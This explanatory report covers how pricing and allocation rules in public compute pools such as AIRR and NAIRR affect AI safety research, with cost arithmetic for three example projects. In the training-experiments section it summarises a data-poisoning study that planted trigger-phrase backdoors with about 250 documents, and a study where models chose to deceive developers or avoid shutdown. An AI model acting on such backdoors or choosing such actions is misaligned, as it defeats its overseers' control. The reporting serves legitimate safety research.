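# How pricing and allocation rules in shared public compute pools affect access for AI safety research

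## What a shared compute pool is and who pays for it

A shared compute pool is a cluster of computers, or a group of clusters and cloud credits, that many research groups use under common access rules. Governments, universities and charities pay for most of these pools. The pools exist because AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and few academic groups can afford enough of their own. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* puts the price of one chip in that machine at around £25,000.

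AI safety research, which studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, is one of many uses of these pools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used Isambard-AI for a study with the company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on "data poisoning", which means deliberately corrupting a model's training data. A few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model. Other groups use the same machine to spot illness in dairy cows, look for heart drug targets and train language models in Welsh and Cornish. How much computing a safety group gets, and how soon, depends on four decisions about each pool: who gets in, what they pay, whose work runs first, and how much capacity to build.

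### The GPU-hour

Pools measure computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, so reserving eight GPUs for one day or one GPU for eight days comes to 192 GPU-hours.

IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, charges users for the time machines are reserved for them, whether or not they compute anything, according to its *Resource Accounting Policy*. Charging starts when the scheduler assigns the machines. A researcher who opens an interactive session on a GPU and then goes to lunch is charged for the idle time.

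Some centres count in node-hours instead. A node is one computer within the cluster, often with four or eight GPUs. Isambard-AI has four per node, so using one GPU for one hour counts as 0.25 node-hours, according to *How Isambard works* by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. Users there must take at least one whole GPU, even for a job that mostly needs ordinary processors, and BriCS counts the time to the nearest second. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputer, has separate counters for GPU time and for the processors and memory that a job takes up alongside its GPUs (Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing* gives the arithmetic). A job that needs a lot of memory can therefore reach a limit while the project still has GPU-hours left.

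The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. A new data-centre chip may do many times as much work in an hour as an old gaming card, but each hour counts as one GPU-hour.

### From application to running job

A request goes through admission, award, queue, run and accounting. For example, a university group might apply for time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK government's free computing service for AI work, through its entry-level route, Gateway. The group must be eligible and then persuade a reviewer. If it succeeds, it receives an allocation, which is a number of GPU-hours to use within a set period. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the application page of the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), lists a Gateway limit of 10,000 GPU-hours over three months and an expected time of about a month from application to access.

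Ten thousand GPU-hours would keep between four and five GPUs running continuously for three months, or all of Isambard-AI running for less than two hours.

Once UKRI approves a project, the AIRRPortal website creates its accounts, storage and permissions within seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Users of Zenith, AIRR's newer machine in Cambridge, still have to accept an invitation, wait for the operators to confirm access, set up two-step login and then install the Python packages they need. Zenith has no central set of packages, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

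The user can then submit jobs. A job is a short script that gives the commands to run, the number of GPUs and a walltime, which is the maximum running time the user requests. A program called the scheduler queues the jobs, starts each one when enough GPUs are free and the pool's priority rules put it next, and stops it if it reaches its walltime. Isambard-AI and Zenith both use a scheduler called Slurm.

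On Isambard-AI, a job will not start unless the project has enough hours left to cover the full walltime requested. If a group with 30 GPU-hours left asks for four GPUs for ten hours, it needs 40 GPU-hours, so the job waits, even if the work would have finished in five hours and used only 20. BriCS does not kill running jobs when a project's balance reaches zero, but it starts no new ones. Unused hours expire on the project's end date.

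### Who pays

The British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). If each chip cost £25,000, the machine's 5,448 chips would account for about £136 million of that. If the chips run continuously for five years, the £225 million comes to roughly 94 pence per GPU-hour, so a full Gateway award gives its recipient about £9,400 of free compute.

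DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) shows more clearly where such money goes. In it, the UK's science department invited universities and other research organisations to host the planned successor, a new £750 million AIRR machine. The department set aside £150 million for novel chips that specialise in running finished models, £250 million for further specialised hardware, and £350 million for conventional hardware and the data centre around it. The £750 million excludes running costs, though the department may add money for them. Would-be hosts had to estimate those costs separately, with lines for energy and staff.

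Those costs are substantial. The new machine will eventually draw 20 to 30 megawatts. At an illustrative 15 pence per kilowatt-hour, running at 20 megawatts around the clock costs about £26 million a year. BriCS pays a premium to run Isambard-AI on renewable power alone, and its team has grown to around 35 people.

Public funding often does not cover the time of the people who use the machine. Gateway awards come with no money, so the salaries of the researcher who writes the experiments and any engineer who helps have to come from a grant or the employer. For companies, UKRI explicitly states that compute can make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of a small firm's feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 25% for a large firm doing experimental development. The firm must cover the rest.

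Pools that charge nothing still require paperwork and waiting, though the amounts vary considerably. In the United States, the NAIRR Pilot (2025) requires a proposal of under three pages and sends proposals to at least two reviewers about once a month. ACCESS (2026), an older American programme, approves most requests in under 24 hours but requires ten pages and a panel review for the largest. Once approved, researchers must also queue for their jobs to start, and they draw a salary while they wait.

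*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation in which the vast majority of surveyed AIRR users said the benefits of access outweighed the time and resources it required. The survey covered only people who had gained access, so it left out groups that gave up after seeing the application form or applied unsuccessfully.

### Who makes the four decisions

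Several bodies make the decisions about AIRR. Ministers decide how much to build, and the government sets the price, which is zero. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over AIRR from the science department, choose the projects and fix the size of each award. BriCS runs the queue. Under its *Resource management* principles, users may submit any technically sound job that fits within the awarding body's allocation and BriCS's queue limits.

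Because of this split, a researcher who runs out of hours can't get more from the helpdesk. BriCS has no control over how many hours a project gets or how long it lasts, so the request has to go back to the allocator. The planned £750 million machine will have the same split, with the host running it and the government keeping control of the access policy.

A pool can also admit researchers without giving them priority. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) scored applications for ordinary processor time out of five and gave no allocation to those below 2.1. Those applicants could still use the machines "opportunistically" at no charge.

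### The main pools

**AIRR (United Kingdom).** AIRR has two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and ranked 15th among the world's supercomputers in November 2026, according to Salmon. Zenith, at the University of Cambridge, opened for early access in August 2026. TOP500 (2026), which compiles that ranking, lists Zenith with 156,672 processor cores, which implies 72 nodes of eight AMD GPUs, or 576 GPUs in all. Zenith replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, which UKRI removed from its Gateway offer on 15 October 2026. Zenith has fewer chips than Dawn but more computing power. The government had announced the £36 million upgrade as a sixfold increase (Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*). The first phase of the £750 million machine should open in early 2028.

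**NAIRR (United States).** The National AI Research Resource pools computers, cloud credits and access to models contributed by federal centres and companies. It is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American basic research. Its pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

NAIRR's size is hard to measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the machines in the pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but most were available to NAIRR for only part of the year. Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October, provided almost 90% of that capacity, so the estimate is a poor guide to NAIRR's size today.

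In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on a five-year, $35 million award. The center will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, build a single national portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. Its listed duties do not include buying GPUs, and the award, which averages $7 million a year, would not buy many.

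**ACCESS (United States).** ACCESS is also an NSF programme, and it covers science in general rather than AI alone. It awards credits that researchers exchange for time on machines at participating centres, so its capacity changes as those centres add and retire equipment. Many NAIRR resources are part of ACCESS, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page.

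The Digital Research Alliance of Canada is the national body that allocates time on Canada's academic clusters, which are housed at universities. It runs a yearly competition for large allocations. Its *RAC available resources* lists the resources offered for 2026, including the Trillium supercomputer and the Arbutus cloud.

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), founded in 2018, pools money from the European Union and participating states to build supercomputers that researchers can use across national borders. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) class it as general-purpose infrastructure, unlike AIRR and NAIRR, which governments set up for AI, and count the EU's supercomputers among the fastest in the world. EuroHPC machines include Discoverer and Karolina, which is at IT4Innovations.

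**University clusters.** Many researchers start on a machine that their own university owns, and some of these are modest. One section of the University of Surrey's AI cluster has 42 GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cards, a gaming model from 2018, and limits jobs to three days. In *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026) advise researchers at the University of Utah to "start building with local resources" and move up to national machines later. Salmon describes a British survey in which almost half of users were on local or private clusters. The true share is probably higher, because the survey overrepresented people who already used the national facilities.

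### Public machines and cloud vouchers

Davies and Vipra define public compute loosely, as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. A government can do this by owning a machine or by paying for time on someone else's.

A government that buys its own machine gets a fixed amount of computing time. Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year, and unused hours can't be saved for later. When people want more time than the machine can supply, they have to wait. The public still owns the equipment when a project ends, and has to house, power and eventually replace it.

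A voucher is a sum of money that a researcher or company can spend with a commercial cloud provider. How much computing it buys depends on the provider's price. A £400,000 voucher buys 200,000 GPU-hours at £2 an hour, or 100,000 at £4. The provider owns the capacity and keeps it after the voucher is spent.

AIRR's *Cloud access call* (2026) piloted this approach by offering small and medium-sized British companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits for around 20 projects, a total of at most about £8 million. Applications were open for one week in July, and university groups could not apply. Companies named a preferred provider, and the Hartree Centre, a public research centre, distributed the credits. According to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* notice, the government plans to reach twenty times AIRR's original capacity by 2030 using both its own machines and cloud services.

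NAIRR already mixes the two and adds donations. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it has promised NAIRR a million hours on H100 chips. That is equivalent to 114 GPUs running continuously for a year, or Isambard-AI running for about a week.

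## What interpretability and evaluation work needs from a computer

Safety researchers use shared machines in different ways. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, usually need a few GPUs and want them available while they work. Evaluators, who run a model on many tasks to test what it can do or tends to do, may need dozens of GPUs for two weeks and none the next month. Groups that train models from scratch to test a safety hypothesis need hundreds of GPUs at once, for days.

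### Interpretability

Most interpretability studies begin with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and those parameters have to fit in GPU memory. At the usual two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room on an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Seventy billion take up 140 gigabytes, and in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ran on two H200 GPUs. Eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold a model of about 250 billion parameters with memory left over for the experiment, but the largest Llama 3.1 needs 810 gigabytes and would fit only if the researcher compressed it.

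The researcher then runs text through the model and records its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every layer produces 4,096 of these for each token (a word or piece of a word). Since thousands of raw numbers are hard to read, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into more readable features. Given a list of activations x, it computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises

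‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the strongest few features. The researcher looks at which texts activate a feature, guesses what it represents, and may switch it off to see how the model's output changes.

Training sparse autoencoders takes little compute by AI standards. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training one on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that training 30 of them on two GPUs took about 17 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and 60 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

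Testing the autoencoders can take more GPU time than training them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training the 16 language-model autoencoders took about 84 GPU-hours, but running six tests on many saved snapshots of each took another 500 to 650. The balance varies with the study. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers an image model, lists about 11 GPU-hours for generating images and extracting activations, and 672 for training.

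Whole studies use hundreds or low thousands of GPU-hours. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) used about 480 GPU-hours (20 GPU-days), including preliminary experiments. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, not counting exploratory runs whose results weren't reported. A researcher applying for compute has to request enough for exploratory runs too.

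Disk space can run out before GPU time does. Storing one layer's activations for a billion tokens of that Llama model takes about 8 terabytes. When Google DeepMind (2024) built Gemma Scope, a public library of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used about 15% as much compute as it took to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Few academic groups could do this, but any of them can download the results. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes free autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A student whose question suits one of those models can avoid most of the computation needed to train autoencoders.

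The remaining work is mostly trial and error, and each trial is short. Measurements took 2 to 28 minutes per model in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The researcher reads the result, changes a few lines of code and tries again. Ten tries could fit in an afternoon with a GPU session already open, but would take ten working days if each one waited overnight in a queue. However, an open session keeps using up GPU-hours while the researcher thinks.

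### Evaluation

Evaluation is mostly inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. In older tests, a model answered thousands of separate questions. Many newer tests evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. The model processes its earlier work again at every step, so a single task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, or many millions.

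*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or a little under $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one coding task on the same leaderboard cost from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. Running one agent on seven of the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800, but the most expensive run on a single benchmark cost $2,829.

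These prices mostly cover one attempt per task, but agents' results vary enough between attempts that a single one is weak evidence. Repeating everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Safety evaluators have another reason to use more compute. If an agent runs out of tokens halfway through a dangerous task, its failure is weak evidence about whether it could have finished. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested this on hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would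 take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to about 14 hours.

An attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from the number of attempts, since at $10 each, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 for a single model.

Ndzomga proposes running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the right order. It predicts their actual scores much less well, and safety evaluators often need the score to judge whether a model can do something dangerous at all. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, where a new and worrying ability would probably show up first.

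A public compute pool can help with only some of this spending. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and MiniMax M2.7, an open-weight model, at $1.20. An evaluator can run the open model on a pool's GPUs without paying by the token, but needs cash to use the closed one.

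API fees can be much larger than GPU costs. *Video2World* (2026) tested nine coding agents, several of them running leading closed models. The tests took about $9,700 in API fees and 286 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $500 at $1.75 per GPU-hour. *FutureSim* (2026) kept fees down by using the model companies' flat-rate coding subscriptions, at about $220 a month each. The researchers thought paying by the token might have cost ten times as much for the most expensive models.

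Some agent tests use a lot of GPU time because the agent needs a GPU to do the task. Each agent in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) had its own A100 for up to ten hours. MLE-Bench, which tests whether agents can build machine-learning systems, allows 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 competitions, so one pass can take up to 1,800 GPU-hours.

Evaluators also work to other people's deadlines. A test of a new model is most useful around the time of its release, while companies and governments are still deciding what to do with it, and the developer picks that date. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single agent benchmark can take weeks when its tasks are run one at a time, which is partly why leaderboards often lack the latest models. They cut this to hours by spreading the same work across hundreds of virtual machines at once. A pool that spread an evaluator's GPU-hours evenly over six months would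 be of little use for a deadline two weeks away.

### Training experiments

Some safety questions are about how a model came to behave as it does, and training several models that differ in only one respect is the cleanest way to answer them. This requires by far the most computing of any work covered in this section. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, so a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, needs four times as many.

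**Stories about AI.** Geodesic Research, a safety group in Cambridge, used Isambard-AI to test whether models learn to misbehave from text about AI systems that misbehave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations, with one model for each kind.

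The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, and those about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

The evidence that good examples help is stronger than the evidence that bad ones hurt. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while bad ones made no difference. The benefit also lasted through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model with good examples and 34% for the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout scored 21%, better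 than the ordinary model. Bad examples did lasting harm only when the team added them late in training.

There is reason for caution because choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and the team wrote the synthetic documents around many of the same scenarios used in the test. General fiction about kindly AI worked much less well. Because of the cost, the team trained only one model per condition, so it could not measure how much results vary by chance.

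Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 256 GPUs. The team priced this at $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU-hour. The rule of thumb gives about 14,000 GPU-hours at the speed the team achieved, so the remaining 6,000 or so went on post-training and overheads. The paper covers four new models trained from start to finish, which implies about 80,000 GPU-hours, excluding any failed runs or shorter experiments.

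In one of those shorter experiments, the team trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the good examples. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on good examples from the start. The extra training would have taken a few dozen GPU-hours. Follow-up studies may therefore need very little compute if someone else has already trained a suitable base model, although establishing this required the full runs.

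The data-poisoning study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

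Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained every configuration three times with different random seeds, which Geodesic could not afford.

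One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests.

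Making a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive the post-training that the team tried. Other researchers have found backdoors that survive post-training in larger models, but they did not plant those during pretraining. The result suggests that such attacks need far fewer documents than people had assumed, but it does not show that anyone can now sabotage a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages.

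By the rule of thumb, the 72 models would take roughly 156,000 GPU-hours at the speed Geodesic achieved, or around 220,000 with overheads like Geodesic's. The nine largest models account for over 70% of that.

It is unclear how much of this work ran on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* presents the study as one of the machine's successes, and the paper's acknowledgements include the Isambard-AI team. But the paper does not link the machine to a particular experiment, and according to the paper, the English-to-German work used Baskerville, a cluster in Birmingham. Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic, ran the 72 large-scale trainings with advice from two colleagues there, so some or all of those runs may have used Anthropic's hardware.

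### Three example projects

Three hypothetical projects represent these kinds of work. Their sizes are fixed, so readers can compare how different access rules affect each one.

| | Who and what | Pattern of use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project A** | A doctoral student's interpretability study | 200 interactive sessions of two hours on 8 GPUs, over six months | 3,200 |
| **Project B** | A small nonprofit's evaluation of a new open-weight model | 64 GPUs for 14 days, with two weeks' notice | 21,504 |
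| **Project C** | A pretraining experiment | Runs of 256 GPUs, over six months | 200,000 |

**Project A** uses about three times as many GPU-hours as the study in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and nearly seven times the 480 GPU-hours in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*. This is mostly because the student uses eight GPUs at a time, while many published studies used one or two. The same 200 sessions on one GPU would take 400 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs make sense for work on large models, and six months of sessions will include many dead ends. The student needs the GPUs about eight times a week, preferably during working hours.

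**Project B** is large for an evaluation. It uses about as many GPU-hours as 12 passes through MLE-Bench, which runs on a weaker chip. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $37,600, close to what Kapoor and colleagues spent evaluating nine models.

A serious test of one model could still use all of it. If the nonprofit ran 100 tasks ten times each and used AISI's full 50 million tokens on every attempt, it would need 50 billion tokens. Each GPU would have to process about 650 tokens a second for the whole fortnight. That should be feasible for many models, because most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that the system can store and reuse, but it would be tight for a very large one.

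**Project C** would cover ten full runs like Geodesic's, enough to train three versions of a model three times each, with one run left over in case another fails. Its size also falls between the two estimates for the poisoning study. Other projects on Isambard-AI have been both smaller and larger. The University of Bristol reports 50,000 GPU-hours for a set of financial forecasting models, 180,000 for video research, over 500,000 for language models in Welsh and other British languages, and one million GPU-hours awarded to a company working on dementia.

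A run of 20,000 GPU-hours takes a little over three days on 256 GPUs and would take more than two years on one. All ten runs would need 256 GPUs for about 33 days of the six months. Those 256 GPUs are about 5% of Isambard-AI, or 44% of Zenith. Geodesic's model fits on a single H100 and the team used many GPUs for speed, so a group with a model of that size could instead use 64 GPUs for 13 days per run.

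### Closed models and engineering help

A compute award does not give researchers access to a closed model's weights. Project A's student can load Llama or Gemma and inspect every layer, but can't do this with the leading commercial models, however many GPU-hours the project has. This limits what interpretability research on public machines can show, because findings about an open-weight model may not apply to a more capable closed one.

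Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane anticipated this problem in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* in 2022, while the United States was still designing NAIRR. They expected developers to keep more of their best models behind APIs, and argued that NAIRR should arrange access to those models and let researchers spend their compute budgets on it (hosted models shared by many users are one way to do this). They also thought an API could let outsiders retrain a model or analyse its inner workings without holding the weights. Outsiders already retrain closed models this way; Souly and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. But researchers can get a closed model's activations only if the developer agrees to provide them.

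Engineering help is the other gap. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week. They had to write their own system to manage hundreds of virtual machines, and they fixed bugs in other people's tools. They discovered that one scaffold had leaked answers to the agents only after they had paid for the runs. A small nonprofit with two weeks' notice could easily spend the first week getting its software to work.

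Training across hundreds of GPUs is harder still, since the software has to split the work between them, keep them synchronized and recover when one fails. Geodesic did not have to write this software, because Tice and colleagues used a free training library from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. They say their paper would not have existed without open-source contributions of this kind.

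## Cost recovery: charging users what the machine costs

Under cost recovery, a pool charges users rates set to cover the cost of owning and running the machine. Many American universities do this. Their researchers pay for GPU-hours out of grants, and anyone with enough money can start without first convincing a reviewer that the project has merit.

### How a pool sets its rate

The pool adds up the costs it expects in the coming year and divides by the GPU-hours it expects to bill:

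rate = annual allowable cost ÷ expected billable GPU-hours

A cost is "allowable" if the funders' rules let the pool pass it on to users. The main allowable costs are electricity, maintenance, staff and depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the machine's working life.

A cluster of 100 GPUs might cost $2.0 million a year, half of it depreciation on $5 million of hardware over five years and half running costs. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the cluster could supply 876,000 GPU-hours. Users won't pay for all of them, because machines need maintenance, gaps open up between jobs and demand drops over the holidays. If users pay for 70% of the hours, the rate needed to cover the annual cost is $3.26 per GPU-hour. If they pay for 50%, it is $4.57.

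The machine costs almost the same whether its GPUs are busy or idle. An idle GPU uses less electricity, but depreciation and salaries don't change, so users pay for the idle hours too. If every hour were billed, the rate would be $2.28. With 70% of hours billed, it is $3.26, and about 98 cents of that covers hours nobody used.

### What the three projects would pay

At $3.26 per GPU-hour, Project A's interpretability study costs about $10,400, Project B's evaluation about $70,100 and Project C's pretraining experiment $652,000. These figures are nearly double what the projects would cost at $1.75, the price Geodesic's team assumed for its training runs.

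Renting from a cloud company now costs more than $1.75 as well. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks posted prices from 75 providers. In November 2026, the median price of an H100 was $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance, which matches the example cluster. Customers often pay less than the posted price. In mid-October, the transaction price of an H100 was $2.74, compared with an advertised median of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Six weeks later, the implied rental price was $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

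The rental terms affect the price as much as the provider does. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists H100s at $5.19 for customers who book them in advance. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists them at $4.50 on demand, but from $0.79 if the customer accepts that Nebius can take the GPU back partway through a job.

| H100 price per GPU-hour | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
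| $0.79, interruptible (Nebius) | $2,500 | $17,000 | $158,000 |
| $2.95, implied market price (EconoTimes) | $9,400 | $63,400 | $590,000 |
| **$3.26, example pool** | **$10,400** | **$70,100** | **$652,000** |
| $3.92, median on demand (Sarı) | $12,500 | $84,300 | $784,000 |
| $5.19, booked block (AWS) | $16,600 | $111,600 | $1,038,000 |

The interruptible price is attractive, but interruptions would cause problems for all three projects. Project A's student could lose a session in the middle of an experiment, and Project B's agents could lose hours of work on a task. Project C's team could save its progress regularly, but losing even a few of its 256 GPUs would stop the run until the team found replacements.

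A pool's price depends mostly on what the pool paid for its hardware, so it can look better or worse as market prices change. According to Sarı, the median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although part of that rise may reflect changes in which chips were on offer. A university that bought its machine before a price rise still bases its charges on what it paid.

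A project that can pay may still not get enough GPUs. Project B needs 64 at once, but with 70% of hours billed, the example cluster has only 30 free on average. Project C needs 256, but the whole cluster has only 100. Even with all of them, its team would need 83 days to use 200,000 GPU-hours. Cloud customers can run into the same problem. Sarı could confirm that GPUs were in stock for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200, though many of the others didn't publish their stock.

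### How a higher rate can drive users away

When a pool sells fewer hours, it has to charge more per hour to recover its costs, and the higher rate can reduce sales further. A small loss of users can therefore lead to a large price rise.

Suppose a lab that bought 10% of the example cluster's billed hours moves to another university. The pool must now recover the same $2.0 million from 551,880 GPU-hours, so the rate rises from $3.26 to $3.62. Some of the remaining users cut back, and the pool has to raise its rate again.

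How far the rate rises depends on how strongly users react to price. If each 1% price increase cuts usage by about 0.5%, the rate rises to $3.82 the next year and $3.92 the year after, and eventually settles near $4.03. By then the pool bills 57% of its hours, and the initial loss of a tenth of its demand has raised the price by 23%.

If each 1% price increase cuts usage by about 1.5%, the rate never levels off. It goes from $3.62 to $4.24, then $5.38, then $7.68. Each increase reduces the pool's income, because the pool loses more from users who leave than it gains from those who stay. The yearly increases shrink if usage falls by less than 1% for each 1% increase in price, and grow if it falls by more.

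Users probably become more sensitive to price once the pool costs more than the cloud. With cloud H100s at $3.92 an hour on demand, the example pool has to bill at least 58% of its hours to stay cheaper. Even in the case where the pool's rate settled, it settled slightly above that price, which gives any lab that can pay for cloud compute a reason to leave. The loop can also run in reverse if cloud prices rise and users come back. Billing 90% of the hours would lower the rate to $2.54.

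Large customers make a pool's rate less stable. If Project C's team ran at a slower pace on the example cluster, it would account for about a third of a year's billed hours. When the project ended, the rate would rise to $4.84 unless other users took over those hours.

A university can stop the loop by covering the shortfall itself. It can also hold the rate steady through a bad year and hope that demand recovers, but if it charges federal grants, federal rules govern how it makes up the difference.

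### The US break-even rule

The federal regulation *Specialized service facilities* (eCFR) governs how American universities charge federal grants for computing, and also covers wind tunnels and nuclear reactors. When the costs are significant, the university must charge each grant for its actual use, according to a published schedule of rates or another established method. The rates must recover the total cost of the service and no more, and they must treat federal grants the same as the university's other activities, including internal use.

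The equal-treatment requirement limits how a university can help people who have no grant. Suppose it wants to give students 20% of the example cluster's billed hours free. It could try to recover the full $2.0 million from everyone else by raising the rate to $4.08, but federal grants would then be paying for other people's computing. To keep the rate at $3.26, the university has to cover the missing $400,000 from its own funds.

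The university must adjust its rates at least every two years to account for any earlier surplus or shortfall. If the example pool sets its rate at $3.26 and then sells only half its hours, it collects about $1.43 million and falls $570,000 short. If sales stay at that level, recovering the whole shortfall the next year would raise the rate to $5.87, compared with $4.57 to cover that year's costs alone. A pool that sells more than it expected has to lower future rates, so it can't build up a surplus to pay for expansion.

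A pool can charge for only so much idle time. The eCFR treats ordinary unused capacity as a normal cost of business, and mentions computer systems built to handle large swings in demand. But if much of a facility sits unused, the government may class it as an "idle facility", whose costs are generally not allowable. Exceptions cover fluctuating workloads and unforeseen changes, though a pool can usually rely on the second exception for no more than a year. A pool whose cluster is half empty after users have left may therefore be unable to pass on all its costs, even if the remaining users would pay them.

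If the cost of a small service isn't material, the university may include it in its general overheads instead of charging users directly. It can also negotiate a different arrangement with the government in extraordinary circumstances.

These rules may change soon. In May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 agencies proposed replacing the wider set of grant rules they belong to. Congress then barred OMB from finalising the replacement until after 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026).

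### Equipment the government has already bought

A pool cannot include depreciation in its user rates for the part of its equipment that the federal government paid for. Otherwise the government would pay for the GPUs when they were bought and again each time a federally funded researcher used them.

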